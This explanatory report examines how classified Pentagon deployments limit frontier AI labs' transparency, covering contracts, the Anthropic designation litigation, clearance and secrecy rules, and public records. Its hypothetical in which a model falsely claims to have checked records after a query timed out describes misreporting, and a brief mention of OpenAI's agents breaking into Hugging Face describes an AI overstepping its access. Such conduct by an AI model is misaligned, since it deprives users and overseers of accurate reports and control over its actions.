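# Classified work and AI labs' commitments to transparency and outside scrutiny

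## Classified work and what the labs have promised

Several frontier AI developers, the few companies that train the most capable AI models, have promised to publish how they manage the risks of those models, let outsiders test them, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. Since 2024, some of these companies have also supplied models to parts of the US government that do classified work, which the law limits who may see or discuss. A lab that does both must keep part of what its models do secret, even though it owes the public an account of them.

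OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, took on both obligations in February 2026. On 27 February it agreed with the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the present administration calls the Department of War) to run its models on classified networks. The next day it published *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), a post in which it quoted two paragraphs of the contract and answered questions about them. On 2 March it added two clauses on domestic surveillance that the parties had since agreed. The full contract is still not public.

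OpenAI claimed in the post that the deal had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified use, including Anthropic's. A reader would need both contracts in full to check that comparison. OpenAI also claimed that it could itself verify that the department kept within the agreed limits, because it runs its own safety software in the cloud and keeps engineers and safety researchers with security clearances "in the loop". This may be a good check, but the people who carry it out work under secrecy rules and can't freely publish what they find, so the public has to rely on the company's account of how it goes.

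### Who may see a secret

Classified information is information that the government has formally marked as damaging to national security if disclosed. The three levels, in order of increasing expected damage, are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. A clearance is the government's decision that it may give a person classified information up to a stated level.

Under the need-to-know rule, a person with a security clearance may see only the classified information that their task requires. An OpenAI researcher with a Top Secret clearance who studies chatbot safety is not entitled to read the logs of an intelligence project. Compartmented projects are more restricted, because the government must admit each person individually, whatever their clearance. The company also needs a facility clearance, which is the government's finding that it may hold classified information or work on classified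 contracts. All these rules apply equally to journalists and to a lab's own managers and directors.

Classified deployment means running a lab's model on a government network that carries classified information. The Pentagon grades its cloud systems by "Impact Level". According to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*, Level 5 is the highest grade for sensitive but unclassified material, Level 6 is the standard for classified data, and Level 7 covers top secret and other highly sensitive work.

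### What each lab promises

The widest promise, and the oldest that all four main labs share, is the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, signed them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each company agreed to publish a frontier safety framework, meaning its rules for testing its most capable models and limiting their severe risks. Each also agreed to red-team its models (have internal and external testers deliberately try to make them fail) and to be open about how it carries out all these commitments. Companies may withhold information if disclosing it would increase risk or give away too much of commercial value, but they should still share the details with trusted parties such as their home governments. A company could probably apply this exception to classified work, though sharing details with the home government is a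 weaker safeguard when that government is the customer.

Of the labs' frameworks, OpenAI's is the one whose current state is hardest to determine. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025, sets out how the company tracks capabilities that could cause severe harm, starting with biological and chemical ones. In it, OpenAI says it shares what it learns "so that society can make well-informed choices". The accompanying announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), promised clearer guidance on how the company evaluates, governs and discloses. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and by 18 August the company was rewriting the framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

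OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), posted on 18 November, is the better guide to current practice. A model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by OpenAI's staff, and again before it goes to customers. The company has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use. Its internal Safety Advisory Group "may" review the resulting decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. OpenAI says it monitors its frontier models across "most" settings inside and outside the company. The qualifiers "may" and "most" matter a good deal when outsiders can't inspect a deployment.

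Some commitments that were once voluntary are now law. Since January 2026, California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, has required large developers to publish and follow a framework, publish a report with each new frontier model, tell the state about critical safety incidents, and refrain from punishing staff who warn of catastrophic risk. Europe's AI Act imposes duties on the makers of the most capable general models, and companies may show that they meet those duties by signing a voluntary Code of Practice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

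The labs have responded by keeping separate documents for their legal duties and their voluntary commitments. On 28 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices meet the Californian and European rules. OpenAI said its Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" and includes internal practices that go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic had made a similar division in December 2025, when it put its Californian duties into a Frontier Compliance Framework and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, as the voluntary statement of what it thinks right. A regulator can hold a lab to the legal document, but where the voluntary one goes further, the lab can change its commitments and answer mostly to public opinion.

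Google DeepMind has had a Frontier Safety Framework since May 2024 and issued a third version in September 2025. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a Risk Management Framework in August 2025.

All four labs also publish a report on the capabilities, tests and safeguards of their main models. OpenAI and Anthropic call it a system card; Google DeepMind and xAI usually call it a model card. SB 53 now requires a report of this kind, but much of the detail readers have come to expect from the longer reports is voluntary.

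Outside testing is still largely voluntary in the United States. Since 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic have let American and British government institutes test models before release, and in September 2026 both pledged to embed outside evaluators in their companies. In Seoul, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed to outside red-teaming in much more general terms.

The labs have promised less about employees' right to speak. In May 2024, OpenAI dropped exit agreements that barred departing staff from criticising the company, after the agreements had become a public embarrassment. Anthropic renounced similar clauses soon afterwards. Google's code of conduct forbids retaliation in general terms, and xAI's framework mentions legal protection for staff who warn government agencies of imminent threats to public safety. These commitments restrain the companies, but a company cannot waive the government's secrecy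 rules on its employees' behalf.

### From Palantir to eight suppliers

Anthropic was the first advanced AI company whose tools ran in agencies doing classified work, and the government and the military had used its models since 2024, according to *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline. Anthropic reached these agencies through Palantir, a data-analysis contractor. Its Claude model worked inside Palantir's Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence and other data.

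In July 2025 the Pentagon announced separate contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, for prototype "frontier AI projects". That December it opened GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial models to all its staff for unclassified work. DefenseScoop reports that Anthropic was the only one of the platform's original partners that also had models in classified use at the time.

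Early in 2026 the department asked for Claude to be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused two of them, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries, and gave the department six months to stop using its products. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department the same day. It said it had asked the department to offer every lab the same terms, and that it opposed the designation of Anthropic.

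On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to deploy AI on its classified networks at Levels 6 and 7: SpaceX (which by then owned xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Some of these build models and others mainly supply computing. It was unclear whether all eight already had authority to operate on those networks, and the department's spokespeople did not answer when DefenseScoop asked. The agreements therefore don't prove that any of the companies' systems were running there.

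Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research and engineering, explained the larger number by saying that it was irresponsible to rely on any one partner. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former Pentagon adviser, thought the expansion necessary and overdue, and expected much of the benefit to come from routine paperwork such as forms and briefing notes. A good deal of classified use may be that routine, but the public has little means of telling how much.

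### Is Claude gone?

Hegseth's six months ended in late August with Claude still in use. On 10 September, Michael told reporters that the department had moved about 90% of the work to other suppliers, and that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago", according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Michael expected to finish the move by the end of September.

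On 5 October the department told the BBC that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products", and it gave MeriTalk the same statement for *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. The BBC had asked because several people, including former defence officials and contractors, said that Claude was still in wide use. They said the department had used it as recently as the week before for research, intelligence work and military operations against Iran. Their account is hard to reconcile with a migration that was nine-tenths complete in early September. Both could be true if the last tenth was the work that was hardest to move, and Kahn did say that a model built so deeply into Maven would be painful to remove. One account could also be wrong. Some of the BBC's sources were anonymous, and the department offered no figures that an outsider could check.

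The lawsuits are still open. Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March under two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, of the federal district court in San Francisco, ruled that the designation under one of the statutes, a defence procurement law (section 3252 of Title 10), was unlawful. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), she also found that the government had violated the Constitution by retaliating against Anthropic for speaking publicly about how it should use AI.

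The other statute is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), and challenges under it go to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. On 25 September that court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains the reasoning. The judges asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable and resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour. They relied on the government's evidence that Claude had declined to help researchers at one agency with their queries, and that Anthropic had objected that an operation under consideration would break its terms of use. A model that stopped cooperating mid-operation might lead to deaths. The majority held that FASCSA, unlike the procurement law, does not require the supplier to have a bad motive;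 the dissenting judge thought that it does. One valid designation is enough to let the Pentagon keep excluding Claude from its systems and its contractors' defence work.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former national security officials who had served under both parties filed a brief in support. They argued that the decision came before its justification, since Hegseth announced the designation four days before formally making it. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* also reports their warning that if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can bring a designation, no company can keep its promise to develop AI safely. The warning is too broad, because the dispute concerned limits on use, and a lab can publish test results without restricting its customer. Still, Anthropic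 argued publicly with a classified customer and lost that customer, and other labs will have noticed, whichever court is right about the motive.

The government opposed the rehearing on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of wide importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). Three cases are few to base a forecast on, and the court had not announced a decision when he wrote.

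Also on 20 November, an interviewer on the business channel CNBC asked Michael whether the Pentagon was using Claude. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a repost of a news account, quotes his answer as "Not for sort of war activities, not for our supply chain activities". This is narrower than the flat statement of October. In May he had described Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding security flaws, as a separate matter for the whole government to handle. His November answer does not rule out uses of that kind, though he may only have been speaking loosely on television.

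## What cleared staff and companies may say

As a senior official, Michael has some room to decide what he tells a television interviewer about the Pentagon's use of Claude, but a lab's own staff have very little. Their duties come, in roughly the order a lab encounters them, from the company's facility clearance, the security specification attached to the contract, the agreement each cleared employee signs, and the review before publication.

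### The company's clearance

A lab needs a sponsor to get a facility clearance and can't apply for one itself. The sponsor must be an agency that wants the lab's services or a contractor that already has a clearance. The *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, sets the conditions and binds companies that handle classified information for the executive branch. The company must be organised and located in the United States and free of foreign control that the government considers dangerous. Its senior manager, its security officer and the official who watches for insider threats all need personal clearances. The company may formally exclude other directors from classified information, which complicates board oversight.

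The company signs a security agreement with the Pentagon, and the clearance lasts until the government ends it. A company that can't or won't protect classified information can lose its clearance and must then return or dispose of all the classified material it holds. As a milder step, the government can invalidate the clearance, which bars the company from new classified contracts and lets it continue existing ones only if the customer agrees.

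The company must also keep a graduated scale of penalties for security violations, and tell the government who was at fault and what action it took. It must report adverse information about any cleared employee, though not rumour. A company that has promised to protect employees who raise concerns must therefore also report them if it believes they mishandled classified information.

These rules limit whom a lab may tell, even within government. A lab may not pass classified information from one agency to another unless the agency that controls the information authorises it. If its model failed on a Pentagon network, the lab would need that authorisation before giving the log to the American institute that tests its models before release. Sharing it with the British institute would be harder still, because disclosure to foreigners needs written authorisation. The lab also needs specific authorisation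 to share classified information with lawyers it hires only for a lawsuit. Even if a newspaper prints the log, the lab must still protect it, so its staff can't confirm or correct the story.

### The contract's security specification

A lab learns from DD Form 254, the contract security classification specification, which facts about its own project are secret, since the general rules don't specify them. An official of the contracting agency signs the form, or the prime contractor signs it for a subcontract, and it becomes part of the contract. A lab that reached the Pentagon through another firm, as Anthropic did through Palantir, would normally get its form from that firm.

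The form records the clearance level the work requires and whether the lab may store or generate classified material at its own site. It also refers the lab to classification guides, which list which elements of a subject are classified and at what level. If a guide lists the error rate of a deployed model as classified, the safety team can't publish that rate. The lab may suggest changes to the guidance, but the agency decides whether to make them.

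Sample wording in the Department of Defense's *Instructions for Completing DD Form 254* (2018) makes all classified information that a contractor receives or generates the property of the government. Under such a term, a lab would not own a researcher's classified notes on a model's failure. The lab may usually keep copies for two years after the contract ends, and needs the agency's permission to keep them longer. The duty of secrecy has no such time limit, so a lab could lose its record of an old failure and still be unable to talk about it.

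### The employee's agreement

Before seeing anything classified, an employee signs Standard Form 312, the Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement, with the US government rather than the employer. The agreement covers classified information in any form, including speech, and binds the employee for life, even after a change of jobs, unless the government grants a written release.

Signatories who are unsure whether something is classified must ask an authorised official before they disclose it. Doubt is supposed to have the opposite effect when officials decide what to classify, because they must leave information unclassified if they significantly doubt the need to classify it.

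An employee who breaches the nondisclosure agreement can lose their clearance, and usually the job that depends on it. The government can also prosecute the employee, ask a court to stop a publication, and claim any money the employee earned from it. The *Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement (Standard Form 312) Briefing Booklet*, which the government wrote for people who brief new signatories, reprints the relevant legal texts.

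The main criminal law is the Espionage Act of 1917. Section 793 of Title 18 sets a penalty of up to ten years in prison for each offence of wilfully giving national defence information to someone not entitled to receive it. The section is older than the modern classification system and applies whether or not the information is marked classified. It also covers people who lose defence documents through gross negligence. Section 798 is narrower and protects classified information about codes and communications intelligence. Neither section makes an exception for disclosures in the public interest. In 2018 a court sentenced Reality Winner, a linguist working for a contractor, to five years and three months in prison for sending a news site one secret report on Russian interference in an American election.

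Prosecution for disclosing a chatbot's mistake seems unlikely unless the disclosure also revealed military information. Losing clearance is the more realistic threat, since it doesn't require a jury and can end a career in classified work.

### Review before publication

A company needs approval to publish even unclassified information about a classified contract. The Code of Federal Regulations applies this rule to brochures and reports to stockholders, and it would presumably also cover a system card with a chapter on military use. The company must state the intended date and medium of publication and submit any later additions. The rule sets no deadline for the government's answer. The company doesn't need approval to announce that it has won a contract, describe the subject in general terms or, in most cases, give the total value. OpenAI disclosed more than this when it quoted paragraphs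 of its agreement in February, so the department presumably consented.

Whether individuals must submit manuscripts for review depends on what they have signed. Standard Form 312 contains no general promise to do so. People who work with sensitive compartmented information, which is mostly about intelligence sources and methods, sign a further agreement that includes this promise, and it lasts for life. The Supreme Court strictly enforced such a promise in *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had published a book without review. The government conceded for the purposes of the case that the book contained nothing classified, but the court still let it take his earnings from the book.

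### Who makes a finding secret

A lab can't classify its own research. *Executive Order 13526 Classified National Security Information* (Obama, 2009) allows only the president, the vice president, agency heads and officials with written authority to make the first decision that something is secret, known as original classification. As of July 2026, the industrial security rules were still based on this order.

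Such an official may classify information only if four conditions hold:

- The official has the authority to classify it.
- The government owns or controls the information, or someone produced it by or for the government.
- It concerns one of eight subjects, such as military operations, intelligence, or the vulnerabilities of systems that matter to national security.
- The official can identify or describe the damage that disclosure could reasonably cause.

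Research that a lab does for itself, on its own data, normally doesn't meet the ownership condition for classification. Under the industrial rules, information that a contractor produces outside a classified contract can be classified only if it incorporates classified information the contractor had already received. The Pentagon therefore can't ordinarily classify a lab's own evaluation just because it dislikes the result.

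Derivative classification is the more common way for a lab's findings to become secret. Anyone who paraphrases or restates classified information in a new document must carry over the old marking. If a researcher reads a Secret log and writes that the model misjudged a convoy's fuel, that sentence is probably Secret too, and she must mark it and put her name to the marking. Her training is supposed to warn her against marking too much. But she risks her clearance if she marks too little, while marking too much mainly harms readers who never learn of the document, so I expect most people in her position to err towards secrecy.

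Statistics can also be a problem because officials may classify a compilation of unclassified facts if the combination reveals something new. For example, forty failures that each look harmless might together show which tasks a military command gives the model.

Nuclear information follows separate rules. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, along with some data on nuclear materials, is "Restricted Data" from the moment it exists, even if no official has classified it. The government claims that this applies even to private work. A lab that tests whether its model can help design a bomb might therefore create Restricted Data without a government contract, which makes the results of such tests unusually hard to publish. How far the government's claim extends is still unsettled. In 1979 the government won a temporary order stopping *The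 Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere.

### Unclassified and still not public

Controlled unclassified information is government information that isn't classified but that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to protect. Personal records are a common example. People don't need a clearance to see it, but they can't freely publish it. The definition excludes information in a company's own systems that neither came from an agency nor was created for one, so a lab's independent research isn't covered either.

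Contracts also limit publicity. The 1999 edition of *DD Form 254*, since replaced, barred the unapproved release of "any information (classified or unclassified) pertaining to this contract". Many defence contracts also include a standard clause that requires the contracting officer's written approval for such releases, except for work the officer has agreed in writing is fundamental research. A lab that expects to publish would do well to seek that agreement before the work begins.

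Labs also impose ordinary confidentiality duties on their staff to protect unreleased models, training methods and customers' business. A breach can lead to dismissal or a lawsuit. The law keeps some routes open for complaints, but these rarely include publishing a blog post.

These restrictions look much alike from outside, and a spokesperson who declines to discuss "sensitive" work could be relying on any of them. They differ in who can lift them. An official with authority to declassify can lift the restriction on classified information, the contracting officer can lift one imposed by a publicity clause, and the lab can lift its own confidentiality rule at any time.

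### A misleading answer on a Secret network

Suppose an alignment researcher, who studies whether models do what their makers intend, has a Secret clearance and supports her lab's model on a Secret network. She finds a log in which a logistics officer asked whether two units had enough fuel for a planned move. The model replied that it had checked both units' records, when in fact one of its database queries had timed out and it had guessed the missing figure. She wants to publish an account of the failure.

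The prompt includes the units' names, their fuel levels and a plan. A classification guide would almost certainly classify those details as Secret, even if paraphrased.

The context includes the command, the date, the software around the model and what the officer did next. Some of this may be unclassified, because text doesn't become classified just by being on a classified network. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, for example, an email whose body contains nothing classified is not a derivatively classified document, even when someone sends it on a classified system with a classified attachment. But the lab still needs approval to release the unclassified context, because it concerns a classified contract, and the customer has little reason to agree.

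The model claimed to have read a record that it had not read. Describing the behaviour in that one sentence reveals no military plan, but a reviewer might still object in good faith that the sentence describes a weakness in a system officers rely on. An enemy who knew that the model guesses after a timeout might try to cause timeouts.

The general mechanism is the part most likely to be released. Perhaps training that rewards answers that look complete teaches models to cover up failed queries. The researcher could have made that claim without seeing the log, because it is about how developers train models.

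Her best course is probably to reproduce the failure on the lab's ordinary computers. She could give the commercial version of the model an invented warehouse and stock, and make some of the queries time out. If the model fails the same way, the lab will have a result that contains no classified information and that the government doesn't own. That result should be ineligible for classification, and the lab could publish the prompts, the failure rate and any fix. She should still ask for a review, because the idea came from a Secret log and she may be a poor judge of what the experiment reveals. A line in the paper such as "we designed this test after an incident in deployment" could disclose the classified event.

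The reproduction would show that a commercial model makes up an answer after a timeout, but the original event would stay secret. Readers wouldn't learn that the model had misled an officer, how often that had happened, whether anyone acted on the answer, or whether the lab had told the Pentagon.

Some failures will also be hard to reproduce in the public model, because the military version may have had extra training on classified data or because the problem may appear only when the model reads long classified documents. Public testing is least likely to catch these failures, and the researcher would have nothing unclassified to publish about them.

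### The ban on hiding mistakes

The officer's superiors and the lab might both prefer that nobody heard about the fuel estimate. Section 1.7 of Obama's order forbids officials to classify information in order to "conceal violations of law, inefficiency, or administrative error", to prevent embarrassment or to restrain competition. The ban depends on the official's purpose, so a log that embarrasses the Pentagon can lawfully stay Secret if it also reveals a planned move. Most logs from a military network probably contain some operational detail, so an official who wants to hide a mistake can often cite a legitimate reason for secrecy. The ban helps more with a bare description of the behaviour, because it is harder to claim that releasing one would cause military damage.

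People who lawfully hold the information may challenge its classification, and the order forbids retribution against them. A lab starts with the contracting agency and, if that fails, files a formal written challenge. After 60 days without a written answer, it turns to the agency that supervises its security, which for a Pentagon contract is normally also the Pentagon. After 120 days, it may appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, whose members come from the State, Defense and Justice departments and other parts of the government. An agency head who loses there can appeal to the president, and the information stays classified in the meantime.

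This procedure is a narrow check. Outsiders can't use it because they don't hold the information. It also excludes documents that someone must submit for prepublication review under a nondisclosure agreement. If the researcher had to submit her paper under such an agreement, she could use the procedure to challenge the log's classification but not the paper's rejection. She could sue over the rejection, though judges usually defer to the government on what would harm national security.

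An outsider can request the log under the Freedom of Information Act. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Exemption 1* quotes the statute's test, which lets an agency withhold records as classified only if they are "in fact properly classified". A judge may examine the classification afresh, but courts often accept a detailed and plausible statement from the agency without reading the records.

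Under the order, officials who misclassify information, even through negligence, can face the same penalties as people who leak classified information, from a reprimand to dismissal. But leakers can also be prosecuted under the Espionage Act, and no comparable criminal law covers overclassification. People who publish classified information cannot safely rely on the defence that it was wrongly classified. In 1979 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Christopher Boyce, who had worked for a defence contractor and passed secrets to the Soviet Union. The court held that under section 798 it does not matter whether the information was properly classified. A court might treat a well-meaning researcher more gently than a spy, but she would be taking a serious risk by publishing on her own judgement, even if she were right that the Pentagon was hiding a blunder.

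## What the public can learn about classified AI contracts

The researcher in that example could at least read the log. Most people who want to judge a lab's classified work have to start with its contract, which they usually can't read either.

### The usual paper trail

The public can learn about an ordinary defence contract from several sources. The Pentagon posts a daily list of its larger awards, which in recent years has meant those of $7.5 million or more. Federal databases record the supplier, the amount, the dates and a short description of the work. Readers can also look up much of a contract's wording without seeing the contract itself, because it cites by number standard clauses from the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main purchasing rulebook.

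The labs' "frontier AI" deals with the Pentagon were instead other transaction agreements, which the law lets some agencies make outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation. The Pentagon uses them mainly for prototypes, and to attract companies that would not accept the usual accounting and intellectual-property rules. The parties negotiate most of the terms anew for each agreement, so an outsider can't infer the undisclosed terms from the regulation.

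These agreements are also harder to find. USAspending.gov, the main public site for tracking federal spending, leaves them out because they fall outside the regulation, according to Jack Poulson's spring 2026 newsletter article, *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed amid degradation of transparency*. Another database listed them publicly, but in late February its website began redirecting visitors to SAM.gov, where they need an account. A data feed for programmers still worked when Poulson wrote.

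Poulson's main example is a $3.5 million contract for "AI platform training" between OpenAI and Cyber Command, the Pentagon's cyberwarfare branch. Hardly anyone had noticed it, although it had paid out more than the $2 million the Pentagon had committed under OpenAI's well-known deal of "up to $200 million". The $200 million is a ceiling, so it is a poor guide to how much work the lab is doing. Poulson also found two fictitious $1 subcontracts to OpenAI in the official records. A security researcher had planted them to expose a weakness and had reported it, but nobody had removed them.

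Even a perfect database would not give the terms of a deal. An outsider can request them under the Freedom of Information Act, but the government can refuse on grounds other than classification. The act's fourth exemption covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that a company has given the government. In 2019 the Supreme Court made this exemption easier to use. A company no longer has to show that disclosure would do it substantial competitive harm, and it may be enough that the company keeps the information private and the government promised to do the same. A lab could probably meet that test for its prices and the design of its safety software, but a limit on what the Pentagon may do with a model is harder to describe as the lab's commercial secret. The statute on other transactions also allows the Pentagon to withhold a company's proposal and confidential technical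 information for five years.

Requests for records are also slow. In April 2024, the American Civil Liberties Union sued the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic eavesdropping agency, for records on its use of AI (Bloomberg Law, *ACLU Sues NSA, Defense Department for AI Spy Program Records*, 2024). Fourteen months later, the parties to two suits over AI at the NSA and the Defense Department were still negotiating or had only begun to exchange records (Mealey's, *Parties*, 2025).

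Congress can ask the companies directly. In late 2026, however, President Trump told federal contractors to notify the White House of such requests and work with White House officials on handling them, according to a news item that ran beside Defense Daily's *Project Meridian Activities ‘Have Been Entirely Opaque,’ Judge Says*.

### OpenAI's excerpts

OpenAI has voluntarily published more of its contract wording than any other lab with a classified deal. When Sam Altman, its chief executive, announced the agreement on 27 February, he said that the department already reflected OpenAI's principles on surveillance and the use of force "in law and policy". Axios' *OpenAI reaches agreement with Pentagon to use AI models* (2026) noted how heavily this relied on existing law, and the paragraphs that OpenAI published the day after the announcement confirm this.

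The main clause lets the department use the system "for all lawful purposes", subject to its operational needs and to established safety and oversight protocols. The limits that follow mostly refer back to other rules:

- The system may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" in cases where law, regulation or department policy requires human control.
- It may not take over other high-stakes decisions if the same rules require a person to approve them.
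- Intelligence work that involves private information must comply with the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches, and with several surveillance laws and orders. "Unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information is out.
- Domestic police work is allowed only as far as the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of troops as police, and other laws permit.

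The quoted clause limits weapons use less than OpenAI's own summary suggests. The company lists "no use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems" as a red line, but the clause applies only where some other rule already requires human control. It also cites the department's directive on autonomous weapons, which doesn't ban them. The directive calls for commanders and operators to be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the department largely decides what is appropriate.

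OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), posted on 8 July, repeats the flat version as a contractual restriction, and Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quoted it again in late November. The full principles that came with the July post are closer to the actual clause. In them, OpenAI declines to rule out all targeting and accepts that a person need not approve each action a system takes, as long as people have made informed decisions about matters such as the type of target, the area and the duration.

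Under the surveillance clauses added on 2 March, the department may not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals. The department understands this to prohibit "deliberate" tracking or monitoring of them, including with personal data it has bought. OpenAI also said the department had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement, but it quoted no contract text for this. According to Poulson, OpenAI's contract with Cyber Command was active at the time. Cyber Command has traditionally shared its chief with the NSA. It is a military command, however, so the exclusion probably doesn't cover it, though the public has no way to be sure.

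The answers to several other questions depend on pages that OpenAI hasn't published. The excerpts don't define "surveillance", "tracking" or "monitoring". They also don't specify who decides whether a disputed use is lawful, or what happens during the dispute. OpenAI says it could end the contract if the government broke the terms, "as with any contract", but it quotes no termination clause, and other transaction agreements don't necessarily include the usual clauses.

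The largest gap concerns changes in the law. OpenAI says the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules as they exist today, so a later administration couldn't loosen the limits by rewriting a policy. In the published text, only the reference to the weapons directive has a date, and one of the others is simply to "applicable laws". A clause elsewhere may fix all the rules as they exist today, but the published paragraphs don't do so on their own. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected to the first version of the post for this reason, telling Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance*, that nothing OpenAI had released would stop the policies from changing.

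### The argument over surveillance

Jain's other objection was about commercial data. US law lets agencies buy Americans' location and browsing records from data brokers, and using an AI model to combine enough of them could amount to mass surveillance without anyone breaking the law. OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, Katrina Mulligan, had told an X user that the Pentagon had "no legal authority" to gather or analyse commercial data at scale. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* showed that she was wrong, citing a declassified 2022 report by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that describes the Pentagon and other agencies doing this.

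The clause of 2 March therefore seems to be a real concession, the only place in the published text where the department gives up something the law allows. The critics replied that the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" undo much of it, and a former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI called "intentional" a "get out of jail free card". Agencies that collect foreigners' communications in bulk also pick up Americans' messages. They call this incidental collection and regard it as lawful. Mike Masnick, who founded the blog Techdirt, argued that Executive Order 12333, which the contract names, permits this kind of collection abroad.

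This objection is strong but isn't quite decisive. Any workable rule on foreign intelligence must allow for some accidents, since an analyst can't know in advance that an American appears in a file. The important questions are what the department must do once it finds the American's data, and whether it may then search for that person by name. Contracts and agency rules can cover both in detail, but the excerpts don't show whether OpenAI's contract does.

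Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubted that the Pentagon would consider it "surveillance" if an OpenAI model compiled dossiers on citizens from government and commercial databases. He also said he didn't believe the contract contained the exclusion of the NSA. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, so his claims call for some caution, but his point about undefined words doesn't depend on who makes it.

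Mulligan's further reply, made public in a colleague's post, was that the contract doesn't cover work under Title 50, the part of US law that governs most intelligence gathering and covert action. Jain accepted that this narrowed the risk but said it "doesn't solve the problem". The Defense Intelligence Agency works partly under Title 50 and partly under Title 10, which governs the military, and it could analyse bought data under Title 10. The March wording should forbid that too if the analysis is deliberate surveillance of Americans, so the dispute again depends on the definitions.

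To keep its models out of autonomous weapons, OpenAI relies more on engineering than on contract wording. It supplies the model only through the cloud, and says a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the device itself. This argument is fairly good for a drone that must keep working after it loses its connection, but less so for software in a data centre that picks targets and passes them to weapons elsewhere. OpenAI also points to its safety software and security-cleared staff.

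Alan Rozenshtein, a former national security lawyer at the Justice Department, thought that only releasing the contract would clear up the confusion. He suspected that either OpenAI knew its red lines were empty or the company and the Pentagon understood the same words differently. Mulligan at first promised a fuller explanation of the terms, but later told a critic that she did not agree she was "obligated to share contract language with you".

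Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, sees a wider problem in what she calls "regulation by contract", in which the government and its suppliers increasingly set the rules for military AI in deals rather than in laws (the university's *Media Tip Sheet*, 2026). Laws are public, but the Pentagon had not released its planned standard contract wording when a legal summary on LexBlog described the plan. The wording would let the Pentagon make "any lawful use" of the AI it buys.

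### Four hundred pages

Most of what the public has learned without the labs' consent comes from a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit against the Pentagon. The Intercept, an investigative news site, brought the suit with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily blacked out. Its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes the documents, which cover the 2025 agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI and some later amendments. Only one contract in the set, OpenAI's, concerns deployment on classified networks. The Intercept was still waiting for the other companies' equivalent documents.

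The readable parts of the contracts show that the companies' relationship with the Pentagon goes beyond selling it a chatbot. All four companies agreed to brief the Pentagon on their models and on where AI is heading, and to comment on its plans for adopting the technology. In return, they could receive briefings on military operations and threats, as well as test data based on the department's own tasks. They were also to help the Pentagon forecast the risks of future models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, objected that companies would be judging the dangers of their own products, and argued for independent assessment instead.

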